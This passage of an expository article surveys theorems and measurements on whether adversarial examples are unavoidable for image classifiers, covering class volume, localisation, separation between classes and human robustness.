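|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
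| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

If λ stayed constant, the volume would shrink exponentially with n. Since λ rises with resolution, the volume shrinks even faster.

A class inside such a box has a maximum density of at least e^(λn). In the bound for the cube, this factor outweighs exp(−πε²) unless the mean squared change per value is larger than about λ/π. For VegSeed, this threshold corresponds to a typical change of 129 grey levels at 32 pixels, half of the brightness range, and 245 levels at 96 pixels. The perturbations that fooled the team's networks were typically between a quarter of a level and two and a half levels, too small for the bound to give any guarantee.

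The method has weaknesses. A VegSeed class has only 300 photographs, so the team made about 100 altered versions of each by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering. They describe this as a numerical device, not an attempt to sample the true distribution. At 96 pixels, the 30,000 or so images barely outnumber the 27,648 dimensions. With so few points, the sample can look very thin in some directions even if the class is not, which may exaggerate the rise in λ. New images could also fall outside the box. On the other hand, a class may fill only a tiny part of its box, in which case its true volume is even smaller than the box's.

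These errors are unlikely to be large enough for the theorem to give a guarantee. For a typical change of two and a half grey levels, λ would have to be more than a thousand times smaller than the VegSeed estimate at 32 pixels. The estimates are less informative about how separated the classes are, because most of the restriction is common to all the images. The box around the whole VegSeed dataset has a λ of 0.43 at 32 pixels and 2.31 at 96.

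The same team found that networks become easier to fool as resolution rises, even though the classes occupy a smaller share of the cube, so these theorems don't explain that trend. Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2018), in *Intrinsic Geometric Vulnerability of High-Dimensional Artificial Intelligence*, argue informally that the classes' small volume may contribute to the vulnerability, because it leaves a network's behaviour in the unused directions almost arbitrary.

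### Classes that allow a robust classifier

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, instead asked what the data must be like if a robust classifier exists. They call a distribution concentrated if it puts nearly all its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with n. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call this "localised", which avoids confusion with concentration of measure.

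Pal and colleagues proved that if some classifier is robust to 2-norm perturbations of a given size, at least one class must be localised, meaning that most of its images lie in a very small part of the input space. If the classes are equally common, all of them must be localised. An image is safe only if it lies deeper inside its class's region than the attacker can move it, and in high dimensions very little of the region's volume lies that deep. For example, if the region is a ball of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions and the attacker can move an image by 0.01, most of the class's images have to lie in less than one part in 20,000 of the ball's volume.

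Localisation isn't enough for robustness, because two classes could occupy the same small region. A robust classifier does exist if the classes are localised and few images of any class lie within twice the attacker's budget of another class's region. This classifier assigns each class its own region and every point within the attacker's budget of that region.

In one of their examples, on a high-dimensional sphere, the distance of first-class points from a fixed point is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1. The second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A flat boundary around the first class separates the two. An attacker who can move points by 0.01 can cause 10% of the first class and almost none of the second to be misclassified. The impossibility theorem for the sphere doesn't apply, because the density of the first class is infinite at the fixed point.

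This is consistent with the earlier theorems, which assume that the data are spread out, but it doesn't provide a way to build a robust classifier for photographs. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) notes that the theorems don't specify how to find the regions or check that real classes are separated.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the separation between classes as the max norm distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. The table gives the smallest distances in grey levels, after they excluded a handful of duplicated or very noisy images.

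| Dataset | Usual attack budget | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 26 | 188 | 207 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 56 |
| SVHN | 8 | 24 | 28 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 | 46 | 57 |

If all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class is correct under any perturbation smaller than r. For CIFAR-10, r would be 27 grey levels, more than three times the usual budget. Yang and colleagues conclude that robust networks lose accuracy because of current training methods, not because the classes are too close together.

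But the measurements cover only the images in the datasets, and the theorem requires the distance between all possible images of the two classes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that close pairs must be rare because none appear in the test sets. Separation is also easy to achieve in the max norm, which is the largest of thousands of pixel differences, so even two photographs of the same class are usually far apart. Large distances between the classes are therefore compatible with robust classification but don't make the right rule easy to learn.

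### What human robustness implies

People usually recognise photographs despite small perturbations. If people are robust to all such perturbations, adversarial examples aren't inevitable for every classifier of natural images. Pal and colleagues infer from this that natural image classes may be localised. Fawzi and colleagues similarly conclude that either some small perturbations fool people, or no smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent vector can describe natural images.

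It is less certain how robust people are. Pal and colleagues call human robustness very good but imperfect, and Veerabadran and colleagues found that even perturbations optimised against networks slightly affected people's choices. The theorems concern the worst possible perturbation, and nobody can follow the gradient of a person's visual system to find it. The network trained on concentric spheres seemed faultless until an attack followed its gradient, so people may also be less robust than they seem.

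Defining the correct class is also a problem, because in most image tasks it is whatever people see in the picture. If a small perturbation made everyone see a dog instead of a cat, researchers could say that the picture's true class had changed. By that standard, people as a group can't have adversarial examples, however close every cat picture is to a dog picture. Shafahi and colleagues call the general question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the limits on robustness depend on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm.

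A robust classifier may also exist but be too hard to find. Zhao describes learning problems where there is enough information to learn a robust classifier. An efficient algorithm can find an accurate classifier for these problems, but no efficient algorithm that relies only on averages estimated from the data can find a robust one. Human vision developed very differently from a network trained on labelled photographs, so even if human vision were perfectly robust, that would not show that such training can produce a robust classifier.
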